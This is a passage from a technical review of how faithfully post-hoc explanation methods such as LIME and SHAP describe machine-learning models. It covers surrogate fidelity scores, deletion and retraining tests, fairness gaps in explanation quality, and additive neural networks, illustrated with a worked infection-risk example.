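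### Four measures of agreement

Label agreement is the share of cases on which the surrogate g and the black box f return the same label. The squared disagreement D is the average squared difference between the probabilities they predict. Burger shows that if patients fell ill exactly as often as the model predicts, D would be the amount by which the surrogate's Brier score was worse than the model's. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for well).

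R² compares D with how much the model's own outputs vary over the same cases:

R² = 1 − D / Var(f).

R² is 1 when the surrogate matches the model perfectly, 0 when it does no better than always returning the model's average output, and negative when it does worse. An analyst can also calculate the error for the explained case x₀ alone, |g(x₀) − f(x₀)|, where g is the surrogate and f is the model.

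For the infection model, LIME's surrogate with equal weights was g = −0.05 + 0.3F + 0.3C, which is off by 0.15 for every combination of fever and cough. The model's outputs (0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7) have a variance of 0.0675.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement, cut-off 0.5 | 4 of 4 combinations | 100% |
| Squared disagreement D | 0.15² | 0.0225 |
| R² | 1 − 0.0225/0.0675 | 0.67 |
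| Disagreement for the patient with fever and cough | 0.7 − 0.55 | 0.15 |

The perfect label agreement depends on the cut-off. If the hospital diagnosed an infection only above 0.6, agreement would drop to 75%, and the only mismatch would be the patient whose prediction we set out to explain. With a cut-off of 0.2, agreement would be 50%. A surrogate that never diagnosed an infection would score 75% with any of these cut-offs, so high label agreement means little when the model gives most patients the same label.

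The two kinds of score also differ on real patient data. *Explainability in action* reports both for LIME's explanations of tree-based models. On data about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, LIME scored 0.832 for agreement on probabilities but only 0.538 for agreement on labels, little better than a coin toss. On breast-cancer data, it scored higher for labels (0.983) than for probabilities (0.883). A version of SHAP designed for trees scored 1.000 for probabilities on every dataset, but only because its contributions are constructed to add up to the model's output.

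A method that returns only importance scores makes no predictions to compare with the model's. *Hybrid Explainable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Sensor‐Based Detection of Metritis‐Causing Bacteria* therefore takes the seven features that a method ranks highest, trains a decision tree to reproduce the model's classes from them, and reports the tree's label agreement. This tests whether the seven features contain enough information to imitate the model, not whether the model uses them. In the infection records, a tree trained on cough and the white-cell count would score 100%.

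### The same surrogate in different test regions

All of these scores also depend on the cases in the test. Suppose we compare two surrogates for the infection model, the one above and the one LIME fits in a narrow neighbourhood (w = 0.25), which is roughly −0.28 + 0.48F + 0.48C. When we test them, we can weight all four combinations of fever and cough equally, or give more weight to those that resemble the patient, as the narrow fit did.

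| Surrogate | R², equal weights | R², more weight near the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted with equal weights | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Fitted near the patient | 0.38 | 0.89 |

Each surrogate outperforms the other in the region where LIME fitted it. The first surrogate's R² rises from 0.67 to 0.73 even though its errors are the same size everywhere, because the model's outputs vary more in the second test.

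The surrogate that uses the white-cell count instead of fever, 0.1 + 0.6 · W · C, is a more extreme case. Its R² is 1 on the patient records but −0.33 on all eight combinations of the three signs, weighted equally. On those combinations, always answering 0.25 would match the model's answers more closely.

Published scores vary just as much. Shrestha and colleagues measured LIME's typical error (the square root of D) at six neighbourhood widths, changing the test region along with the width. For a simple probabilistic classifier trained on diabetes data, the error rose from 0.018 at the narrowest width to 0.687 at the widest. A surrogate that always answered 0.5 would have done better at the widest, since its error can never exceed 0.5. For the same kind of classifier trained on data from liver patients, the error rose from 0.047 to 0.449 and then fell to 0.023. When the error is low, D alone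 doesn't show whether the surrogate is good or the model's output hardly changes in that region.

Burger's remedy is to compare the surrogate with an explicit alternative r, such as a constant prediction, on the same inputs:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f).

A skill of 1 means the surrogate matches the model perfectly, and a skill of 0 means it is no closer to the model than r is. If r is the model's average output over the test cases, skill equals R².

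Burger used this score to test whether a good average can hide a poor match near the explained case. The black box was a neural network trained to separate two classes in a set of 2,000 points, where each class formed one of two interlocking crescents. Burger chose 50 locations where the network gave each class a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each location, Burger fitted a logistic regression to the network's classifications of 3,000 randomly shifted copies of it and tested the regression on 4,500 new copies. The constant prediction was the network's average output over the 3,000 copies.

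| Distance from the explained location | Share of test copies | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Near the explained locations, the surrogate's probabilities were typically off by about 0.33 (the square root of 0.1094), compared with 0.23 over the whole neighbourhood. The overall score looks much better because most of the copies were far from those locations. When Burger fitted the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its classifications, the disagreement near the locations barely changed, from 0.1094 to 0.1093.

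This test was hard because Burger chose only undecided cases and the random shifts had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the radius of the crescents, so few copies landed close to the case. A narrower neighbourhood would probably have given a better match there, but an analyst who saw only the overall skill of 0.742 would have no reason to try one. Burger therefore recommends reporting both the overall score and the score near the case, each measured on inputs not used to fit the surrogate.

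### Matching the patient or the neighbourhood

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduces LEAF, a software framework that measures separately how well a surrogate matches the model on the explained case and on altered copies of it. *Local fidelity* is the F1 score on the altered copies, a form of label agreement that ignores copies both models classify as negative. *Local concordance* is 1 − |f(x₀) − g(x₀)|, or 0 if that is negative, where f(x₀) is the model's output for the case and g(x₀) is the surrogate's output using only the K features shown to the user. LEAF also measures how much the list of K features changes between runs.

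LIME and SHAP have opposite strengths on these measures. In one example, a random forest used ten personality traits to predict whether a person often consumes caffeine, and each explanation showed four of them. LIME scored 0.762 for local fidelity and 0.78 for concordance, while SHAP scored 0.375 and 0.949. SHAP's concordance would have been perfect with all ten traits, but the contributions of the four it showed added up to 0.67 instead of the forest's output of 0.72.

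The comparison of local fidelity is slightly unfair to SHAP. LIME fits its surrogate to the same kind of copies that LEAF uses for the test, as the LEAF paper acknowledges. SHAP explains only one prediction, so LEAF has to turn its contributions into a surrogate by dividing each one by the difference between the patient's value for that feature and the average value. For the infection patient, fever and cough each get a coefficient of 0.225/(1 − 0.5) = 0.45, and the surrogate is −0.2 + 0.45F + 0.45C. It matches the model exactly for the patient, but its R² over all four combinations is 0.5, compared with LIME's 0.67.

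LEAF's last measure, *prescriptivity*, tests changes that a doctor might make based on a surrogate. LEAF uses the surrogate to calculate the smallest change that should bring the patient to the boundary between two classes, then checks the model's output for the changed record. For a fictional 49-year-old smoker, a neural network gave a heart risk of 0.81. Using SHAP's top three features, LEAF calculated a set of changes that included lowering her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5. The network's output for the changed record was 0.49, close to the intended 0.5.

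The LEAF paper chose that patient because the calculation worked well. In tests on the caffeine data with six types of classifier, the suggested changes were reliable mainly for linear and logistic models, which need no surrogate. LIME and SHAP both had very poor local fidelity for the neural network, and showing more features helped little. On three medical datasets with 15 to 279 features, SHAP had to estimate its values by sampling. Its explanations then varied between runs, and its concordance was limited.

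### Averages that hide groups of patients

A test region can also contain groups of people for whom the surrogate works badly. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the model for 95% of 900 adults and 60% of 100 children. Its overall label agreement is 91.5%, so a paediatrician who relied on that figure would greatly overestimate how often the surrogate matches the model for children.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define two measures of this problem in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. The first is the difference between overall fidelity and fidelity for the worst-served group, which is 31.5 percentage points in the invented example. The second is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups, which is 35 points in the same example. They calculated both measures for four explanation methods, using logistic regressions and neural networks as the black boxes.

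The largest gaps were outside medicine. When LIME explained a neural network's income predictions, label agreement differed by 20.6 points between women and men. For a network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, agreement for the racial group with the lowest agreement was 21.4 points below the average. SHAP had no gaps when it showed every feature, but it did when it showed fewer.

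One of the datasets contained 21,139 intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict who would die. Balagopalan and colleagues measured agreement on labels and also by AUC. Here, AUC is the probability that the surrogate assigns a higher risk of death to a randomly chosen patient who the model predicts will die than to one who the model predicts will survive. The table gives the gaps between women and men. A generalized additive model is a sum of curves, one for each feature.

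| Surrogate | Black box | Gap in label agreement (points) | Gap in AUC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Logistic regression | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| LIME | Neural network | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Generalized additive model | Logistic regression | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Generalized additive model | Neural network | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Decision tree | Logistic regression | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| Decision tree | Neural network | 2.0 | 3.0 |

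The gap for the decision tree that imitated the logistic regression is small by one measure but large by the other. The 8.1-point gap is more than twice the 3.6-point difference between the sexes in how well the regression itself predicted deaths.

Such gaps matter to anyone who uses a surrogate to check a model for bias. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 0.30 for women and 0.20 for men, while the surrogate's outputs are on average 0.05 too low for women and 0.05 too high for men. The surrogate's average is then 0.25 for both groups, which hides the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate misstates the difference between two groups' average outputs by exactly the difference between its average errors for them.

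They tried several repairs:

- They trained LIME's surrogates twice, giving extra weight the second time to the copies that the first surrogate had misclassified. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases.
- They trained the decision trees on equal numbers from each group. This made no significant difference overall, and for the logistic regression on the intensive-care data it widened the gap substantially.
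- They retrained the neural networks to treat the groups more equally. On the bar-exam data, the decision tree's gap in label agreement fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but its gap in AUC rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

The smallest group did not always have the worst explanations, which suggests that more data from small groups would not be enough. To look for the causes, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, simulated 20,000 people in two groups and explained the resulting models with LIME. Unequal group sizes in the training data produced gaps in label agreement of at most 1.6 points. The gap reached about 4.5 points when the training data left out part of one group's range. It reached 27.6 points when the same feature affected the outcome differently in the two groups and the neural network's inputs did not include group membership.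 Adding group membership to the inputs reduced this gap to 5.9 points. So removing sex or race from a model's inputs, which designers may do for fairness, can make its explanations less equal.

Other studies have found similar differences. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a healthcare study in which LIME and SHAP had significantly lower fidelity and stability for minority patients. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of language models' outputs for sentences about women and men. Explanation quality differed significantly in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of model, explanation method, measure, dataset and training run. The study tested faithfulness by removing or masking words, not by comparing a surrogate's outputs with the model's.

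Such gaps may lead to worse decisions, but this is less certain. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relied on a model and its explanations. The officer's decisions were less accurate for the group whose explanations were less faithful, but they based the officer's behaviour on experiments with a different task.

### A close copy can be a poor predictor

Even a surrogate with high fidelity for every group may predict the real outcome badly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model to the network's predictions and another directly to the costs. The surrogate reproduced the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. The R² for the actual costs was:

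| Model | R² for actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduced most of the network's behavior, but not the part that made the network better than a linear model. Anyone who wanted a simple formula for costs would have done better to fit one to the actual costs rather than to the network's predictions.

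The surrogate did much worse than the other linear model, which is surprising. If Eshbaugh had fitted and scored both on the same records, only the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs could make their scores differ. That part would have to make up nearly all of the network's error, because the gap is 0.11 and the network left only 0.13 unexplained. Differences in how the models were fitted or tested may therefore have contributed to the gap.

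Eshbaugh's second experiment trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only data from the middle 80% of the income range. The network's linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth. The surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle range, but more accurately in the richest tenth. In the poorest tenth, fidelity fell to 0.289 and the network was more accurate. Fidelity therefore did not indicate which model predicted prices better.

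Researchers nevertheless often treat explanations of a model as findings about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data. In simulations where the true relationship was linear, the explanations typically did not match the features' real effects, often even in sign. One reason is that even when increasing a feature always raises the outcome, its SHAP value is negative for anyone whose value of that feature is below average. Dividing each contribution by the feature's distance from its average, as LEAF does, helps but does not solve the problem. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using the explanations only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

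## Testing whether the features named are the ones the model uses

A surrogate can match a model's outputs without using the same features, so researchers also test the features that an explanation names. In some tests, they change those features in the input and record how the model's output changes. In others, they explain a model whose workings can be read directly, and check whether the explanation names the features it actually uses.

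### Removing the named features

In a deletion test, the analyst removes a case's features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. In an insertion test, the analyst starts from an empty case and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. One summary of the deletion test is the average drop,

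(1/K) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without its k top-ranked features)],

where the sum runs over k from 1 to K.

For the infection patient, whose risk is 0.1 + 0.6 · F · C, removing a sign means setting it to 0. Removing fever first lowers the risk from 0.7 to 0.1, and the average drop is 0.6. The misleading surrogate, which uses the white-cell count instead of fever, ranks the count and the cough equally. If the count is removed first, the average drop is 0.4, but if the cough is removed first, it is 0.6, and the wrong explanation scores as well as the right one. Insertion distinguishes the two explanations in either order, because the risk does not rise until fever is restored.

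Other tests use only the set of features the explanation names. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's output when the analyst removes the named features, and *sufficiency* is the drop when only the named features remain. The *prediction gap on important features* (PGI) is the average size of the change in output, E|f(x) − f(x′)|, when the analyst randomly alters only the named features. The *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU) is the same average when the analyst randomly alters only the other features. In the table, altering a sign means redrawing it with a 50% chance of being present.

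| Test | Better score | Names fever and cough | Names cough and white-cell count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | High | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sufficiency | Low | 0 | 0.6 |
| PGI | High | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| PGU | Low | 0 | 0.30 |

The wrong explanation gets the maximum score for comprehensiveness because removing the cough alone lowers the risk to 0.1. Conversely, if a model diagnosed an infection from either sign alone, an explanation that named only fever would pass the sufficiency test but fail the comprehensiveness test.

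*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) used prediction gaps to compare six explanation methods with random rankings of the features. In a logistic regression trained on applications for home-equity credit, randomly altering the features that LIME ranked highest changed the predicted probability by 0.076 on average, compared with 0.045 for SHAP's top features and 0.039 for features ranked at random. SHAP did only slightly better than random ranking, but the test may suit it badly. If the random changes are about the same size for every feature, the features with the largest coefficients produce the largest gaps, but SHAP assigns such a feature almost no importance when the applicant's value is close to average.

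All of these tests are flawed because removing features creates inputs unlike any the model has seen. Parts of an image can be greyed out, but a patient record has no natural blank. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that a model will fill such a gap with its own value or treat it as an improbable one, such as infinity. Deleting the infection patient's fever, for example, leaves a combination of signs that no record contains. With a trained model, a large drop could then mean that the input was strange, not that the feature was important.

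### Checking the size of the contributions

Deletion tests use only the order of the features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also test the numbers. Their measure is

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where I is a random change to the input and φ is the list of contributions. The product I · φ is the change in output that the explanation predicts, and the other bracket is the change that actually occurs. Lower infidelity is better.

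Suppose one explanation gives fever and cough 0.3 each and another gives them 0.6 each. If the test removes one sign at a time, the risk falls by 0.6 each time, so the first explanation has an infidelity of 0.09 and the second 0. If the test removes both signs together, the risk still falls by 0.6, but the first explanation has an infidelity of 0 and the second 0.36.

Yeh and colleagues proved that many familiar explanation methods are the best possible for some choice of changes to the input. If the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the best explanation is the model's gradient. If they remove single features, it is occlusion, which records how much the output falls when each feature is removed. If they remove groups of features drawn with KernelSHAP's weights, it is the Shapley values. An analyst who picks the changes therefore favours one method, perhaps without knowing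 it.

### Removing features and retraining

To deal with unfamiliar inputs, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replace the top share t with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. The score is the loss of accuracy,

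A(0) − A(t),

where A(t) is the average test accuracy of five networks trained at that level of removal. A better ranking should cause a larger loss.

Retraining a network on altered images greatly reduces the loss of accuracy. A standard network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on such images, not because information was lost. With retraining, three widely used gradient-based methods ranked pixels no better than chance.

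However, the retrained networks are not the network being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the reason is harder to determine. Suppose the infection model uses only fever, and the hospital deletes fever from all its records and retrains the model. The new model can use the white-cell count instead and be just as accurate. Fever therefore scores zero, the same score the count would get, although the original model relied on fever alone.

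Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend testing several levels of removal, because accuracy drops sharply once every feature in an interchangeable set has been removed. For the infection records, this would show that fever and the count matter as a pair, but not which of them the original model used.

Retraining can introduce clues as well. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method picks out exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR is also persistently biased towards blurry heat maps.

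### An audit of malnutrition models

A recent audit shows how hard removal scores can be to interpret. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, trained models to predict one of four levels of malnutrition from 253 regional records in Madagascar, each with 83 features. For 30 test cases, they replaced the k top-ranked features with average values, without retraining, and calculated

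F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without its k top-ranked features)| / |f(x)|.

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.)

| Features removed | Boosted trees, SHAP | Boosted trees, LIME | Neural network, SHAP | Neural network, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.839 | 0.984 |
| 5 | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.807 | 0.976 |
| 10 | 0.620 | 0.621 | 0.734 | 0.957 |
| 41 | 0.620 | 0.621 | 0.703 | 0.773 |
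| 82 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.735 | 0.734 |

By Ralinirina and colleagues' formula, a score of 1 means that removing the named features did not change the output, yet they take a score near 1 to mean that those features matter. The scores mostly fall as more features are removed, which fits the formula better than their reading, because removing more features should usually change the output more.

For the neural network, the formula implies that removing LIME's top three features changed the output by only 1.6% on average, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16.1%. Ralinirina and colleagues nevertheless conclude from LIME's 0.984 that its top three features were important to the network. The fall from 0.984 to 0.734 means that most of the effect came from features LIME had ranked lower. On these figures, SHAP's ranking was better, at least for a test that replaces features with their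 averages.

For the boosted trees (an ensemble in which each tree corrects the ones before it), removing three features changed the output by 38%, and removing 79 more made no further difference. The model may have relied on only a few features and both methods found them, which would be a good result. Ralinirina and colleagues instead attribute the flat scores to overconfidence. They argue that the model's probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that removing any features would have shifted them by about the same amount. Removing three features at random would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the audit did not include that test.

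The same confusion affects the audit's "Trust Score", which averages F with a measure of stability. LIME's explanations of the boosted trees scored lowest, at 0.640, partly because removing the features they named had a large effect.

### Explaining models whose reasons are known

One way to know a model's true reasons without inferring them from changes in its output is to train it on synthetic data in which only certain features determine the answer. But the model may use correlated features instead, just as the infection model could use the white-cell count in place of fever. A correct explanation of that model would then count as an error. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by generating independent features, so that none can substitute for another. They prove that any accurate model must then follow the pattern they built into the data.

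Another way is to test the explanation methods on models simple enough to read. Velmurugan and colleagues trained decision trees and treated the features on a patient's path through the tree as the true reasons for its prediction. On diabetes data, LIME's top features included 99.8% of the true ones and SHAP's included 94.0%. On breast-cancer data, both methods found about 85%. The diabetes figures are less impressive than they look because the data have only eight features and the test appears to have allowed each method about five, so random choices would have found roughly 63%.

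Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, checked the size of each contribution as well. Their models are sums of separate parts,

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x),

where each part depends on one feature or a few. The true contribution of a part is simply its value. If a part depends on several features, they add up the contributions that the explanation gives to those features and compare the total with the part's value.

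They first generated 2,000 random formulas, 16 of which were unusable. SHAP could explain 91% of the models and LIME 39%. Failures often occurred because altered inputs fell outside the range where a formula was valid. The errors of all five methods tested grew with the number of features and with the number and complexity of the joint effects. LIME seemed to improve as features were added only because the larger models it could explain were the simpler ones.

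Carmichael and Scheirer then trained additive models on real data. The table gives the average cosine distance between the true contributions and those in the explanation, where 0 means identical proportions and 1 means no similarity.

| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Sum of curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Additive neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
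| COMPAS | Sum of curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Additive neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home-equity credit | Sum of curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home-equity credit | Additive neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

One input to the house-price network was based on the proportion of Black residents in each town. SHAP recovered fairly accurately how the predicted price depended on this input, but LIME recovered only the input's average contribution, so an analyst using LIME to look for racial bias would have missed the pattern.

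SHAP's near-perfect scores are due in large part to the design of the test. The infection model has one part, 0.6 · F · C, which contributes 0.6 for the patient with both signs. SHAP gives fever and cough 0.225 each. Because SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, Carmichael and Scheirer add back the part's average value, 0.15, which brings the total to exactly 0.6. The explanation passes, although it still suggests that fever and cough each have a separate effect. Exact Shapley values would pass for any model of this form, so SHAP's remaining errors presumably come from sampling and other approximations.

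The same design puts LIME at a disadvantage because Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each LIME coefficient by the feature's value and leave out the intercept. If a model squares a feature whose value is 1, the feature's true contribution is 1. The best-fitting straight line very close to that point is 2x − 1, so the test counts LIME's estimate as 2.

Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite ranking on the same home-equity data. LIME's top features matched the true ones 91% of the time, compared with 19.5% for SHAP's and 14.9% for random choices. Their model was a logistic regression, and they took its coefficients as the truth. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, reject using coefficients to judge methods that report contributions. For example, income may have a large coefficient but do nothing to distinguish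 an applicant whose income is average. Which method counts as more faithful therefore depends on whether the explanation is supposed to report coefficients or contributions.

### From transparent models to deep networks

Success on additive models is weak evidence that a method will be faithful on ordinary networks, which usually contain more joint effects, each involving more features. Carmichael and Scheirer accept that their test can expose a bad method but cannot prove a method faithful for all models. They also argue that a method that fails on additive models should not be expected to do well on black boxes.

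Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang tested small neural networks directly in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*. These networks divide all possible inputs into regions and apply a separate linear formula in each. Software can extract the formulas exactly, which gives a true ranking of the features for every case.

They trained networks of varying complexity on German credit data and used LIME and SHAP to explain the predictions for 50 applicants. Both methods became less accurate as the number of regions grew. At 634 regions, an average of 12.8% of LIME's top five features and 18.8% of SHAP's were in the correct position. The two methods also agreed less with each other, giving the same position and sign to 82.0% of top-five features at 11 regions but 24.4% at 634.

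These networks had only two layers of 20 units, which makes them far smaller than a network that reads medical scans. But the most complex ones had begun to overfit, so a careful analyst would not have chosen them. The formula for a very small region describes only tiny changes to the case, while LIME and SHAP cover much larger ones, so some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

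The results also weaken the argument that failure on a simple model predicts failure on a network. On data about toxicity in water, LIME's ranking had almost no correlation with the true ranking for an additive model (−0.041), but matched it almost perfectly for a small neural network (0.998). How well a method does seems to depend on the shape of the particular model, which the analyst does not know for a deep network.

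### Whether the tests agree

*XAI-Units* (2025) observes that most tests can only rank methods against each other, because they have no true contributions to compare with. These rankings often conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, and the method that one measure ranked highest often ranked lowest on another.

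More recent results are mixed. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 13 explanation methods and 17 measures to models that read documents such as forms. Several measures of faithfulness agreed moderately to strongly with one another. A measure called monotonicity and a version of infidelity that replaces features with noisy values did not agree with the others, and Saifullah and colleagues judge both unreliable.

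Occlusion came out as the most faithful method overall, but it removes features and records the change in output, as many of the tests do. Occlusion and these tests could therefore agree even if their shared procedure is flawed.

Velmurugan and colleagues' trees can be used to check one kind of test against the other. The researchers compared explanations with the tree, and they also moved the named features just outside the range that the explanation treated as relevant and measured how much the output changed. On the breast-cancer data, LIME and SHAP had found the true features equally well, but the measured change was 38% for LIME and 67% for SHAP. For bike rentals, almost all of the methods' top-ranked features were on the tree's path, yet the measured change was zero for both, so explanations that named the right features would have failed a test based on changing the input.

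Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are not just measurement error. They prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. In their view, a list of important features is ambiguous. It could mean that the prediction depends on these features, that the features are enough to produce it, or that their scores predict how it changes when the features change. Each test checks a different one of these claims.

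The main example is the notice that US lenders must send to applicants they reject, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley calculation splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

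Shanklin and colleagues conclude that analysts should choose a test based on how readers will use the explanation, and should justify that choice. This is sensible advice, but even a well-chosen test may depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs.

### Agreement with a doctor's expectation

Asking doctors whether an explanation makes medical sense does not show whether it is faithful, because doctors judge it by what they know about the disease, and a faithful explanation has to describe the model. A faithful explanation will match what a doctor expects only if the model uses the evidence that a doctor would use, which is often what the doctor is trying to find out.

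A hospital that chose its explanation method by doctors' ratings would reject the faithful explanation of the patient-ID model and would tend to pick a method that hides this kind of fault. Carmichael and Scheirer warn of a similar problem when analysts adjust a method's settings until its explanations "look right".

In the Madagascar audit, rice production, rainfall anomalies and market prices consistently ranked among the top three features across models and explanation methods, and anyone who knows about food security would find them convincing. Yet removing LIME's top three features barely changed the neural network's predictions.

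## How networks are constrained to be explainable

Designers can restrict a neural network so that the explanation is part of what it computes, instead of testing an explanation after training. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 200 papers on such networks in medical imaging alone.

Some restrictions apply to the network's architecture, the way its parts are connected, and make certain computations impossible. Others are penalties in the training objective, which discourage certain computations. Architectural restrictions can make an explanation exact, though often for only one step of the computation, while penalties can only make a simple explanation more accurate.

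### One curve per feature

An additive network has the form

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K).

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give each feature its own small network and train the networks together. Each network has one input and one output, so a graph can show everything it does. To explain a patient's risk, we read one value off each graph and add the values. The graphs show the model's exact computation, so there is no neighbourhood to choose and no sampling error.

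Ordinary small networks tend to learn smooth curves and miss real jumps, such as those in intensive-care data for bilirubin, a measure of liver function. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also use units that multiply the input by e^w instead of w. A weight of 4 gives a slope of about 55, so the network can learn a steep jump without large weights.

An additive network cannot compute a joint effect. Suppose 0.1 + 0.6 · F · C is now the patients' true risk of infection, and a hospital trains an additive network to predict it. The additive network with the smallest squared error is −0.05 + 0.3F + 0.3C, the same formula that LIME found with equal weights. The last column of the table shows the result of adding the contributions on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes.

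| Fever F | Cough C | True risk | Additive network | Additive on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The additive network is off by 0.15 for every patient, a mean squared error of 0.0225, the same as the surrogate. But the surrogate only misdescribed the model, so the doctor still got the right risk, 0.7, with a wrong explanation. The network's explanation is correct, but it gives the same patient a risk of 0.55. Fever adds 0.3 to the network's estimate, as the explanation says, but that is not how fever affects the patient's actual risk. At a cut-off of 0.5, no diagnosis changes. If the network adds effects on the log-odds scale, the mean squared error falls to about 0.0055 and no risk is negative, but the explanation still omits the joint effect.

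The white-cell count always accompanies fever in the records, so training could assign the 0.3 to fever, to the count or partly to each. The graphs would show which of these happened, but a surrogate fitted only to these records could not.

Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, relax the restriction by letting each small network take a weighted sum of features:

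f(x) = μ + Σ βⱼ · hⱼ(wⱼ · x).

A single small network is then enough for the infection example. It takes F + C as input and returns 0.1 if the sum is 0 or 1 and 0.7 if it is 2.

Such sums become unreadable when there are many features, so Yang and colleagues add further constraints. They limit the sum of the absolute weights in each list, which pushes many weights to zero, and penalise curves that bend sharply. They also require the lists to be orthogonal (at right angles to one another), so that no two small networks use nearly the same sum. The squared weights in each list must add up to 1. If the limit on the absolute weights is also 1, only one weight in each list can be nonzero, and the network is again purely additive. An equal mixture of fever and cough needs a limit of at least √2, or about 1.41.

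### Evidence from small image patches

BagNet applies the additive idea to images. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, restrict a deep network so that it calculates the evidence for each class separately from every small patch, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The class score is the average over all patches, so a heat map of the evidence shows exactly how much each patch contributes. If an analyst alters several places more than a patch width apart, the effects add up:

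ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σδᵢ) = Σ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)],

where ℓ is the class score and each δᵢ is one alteration. The infection model breaks this rule, because removing fever and cough together lowers the risk no more than removing either one alone.

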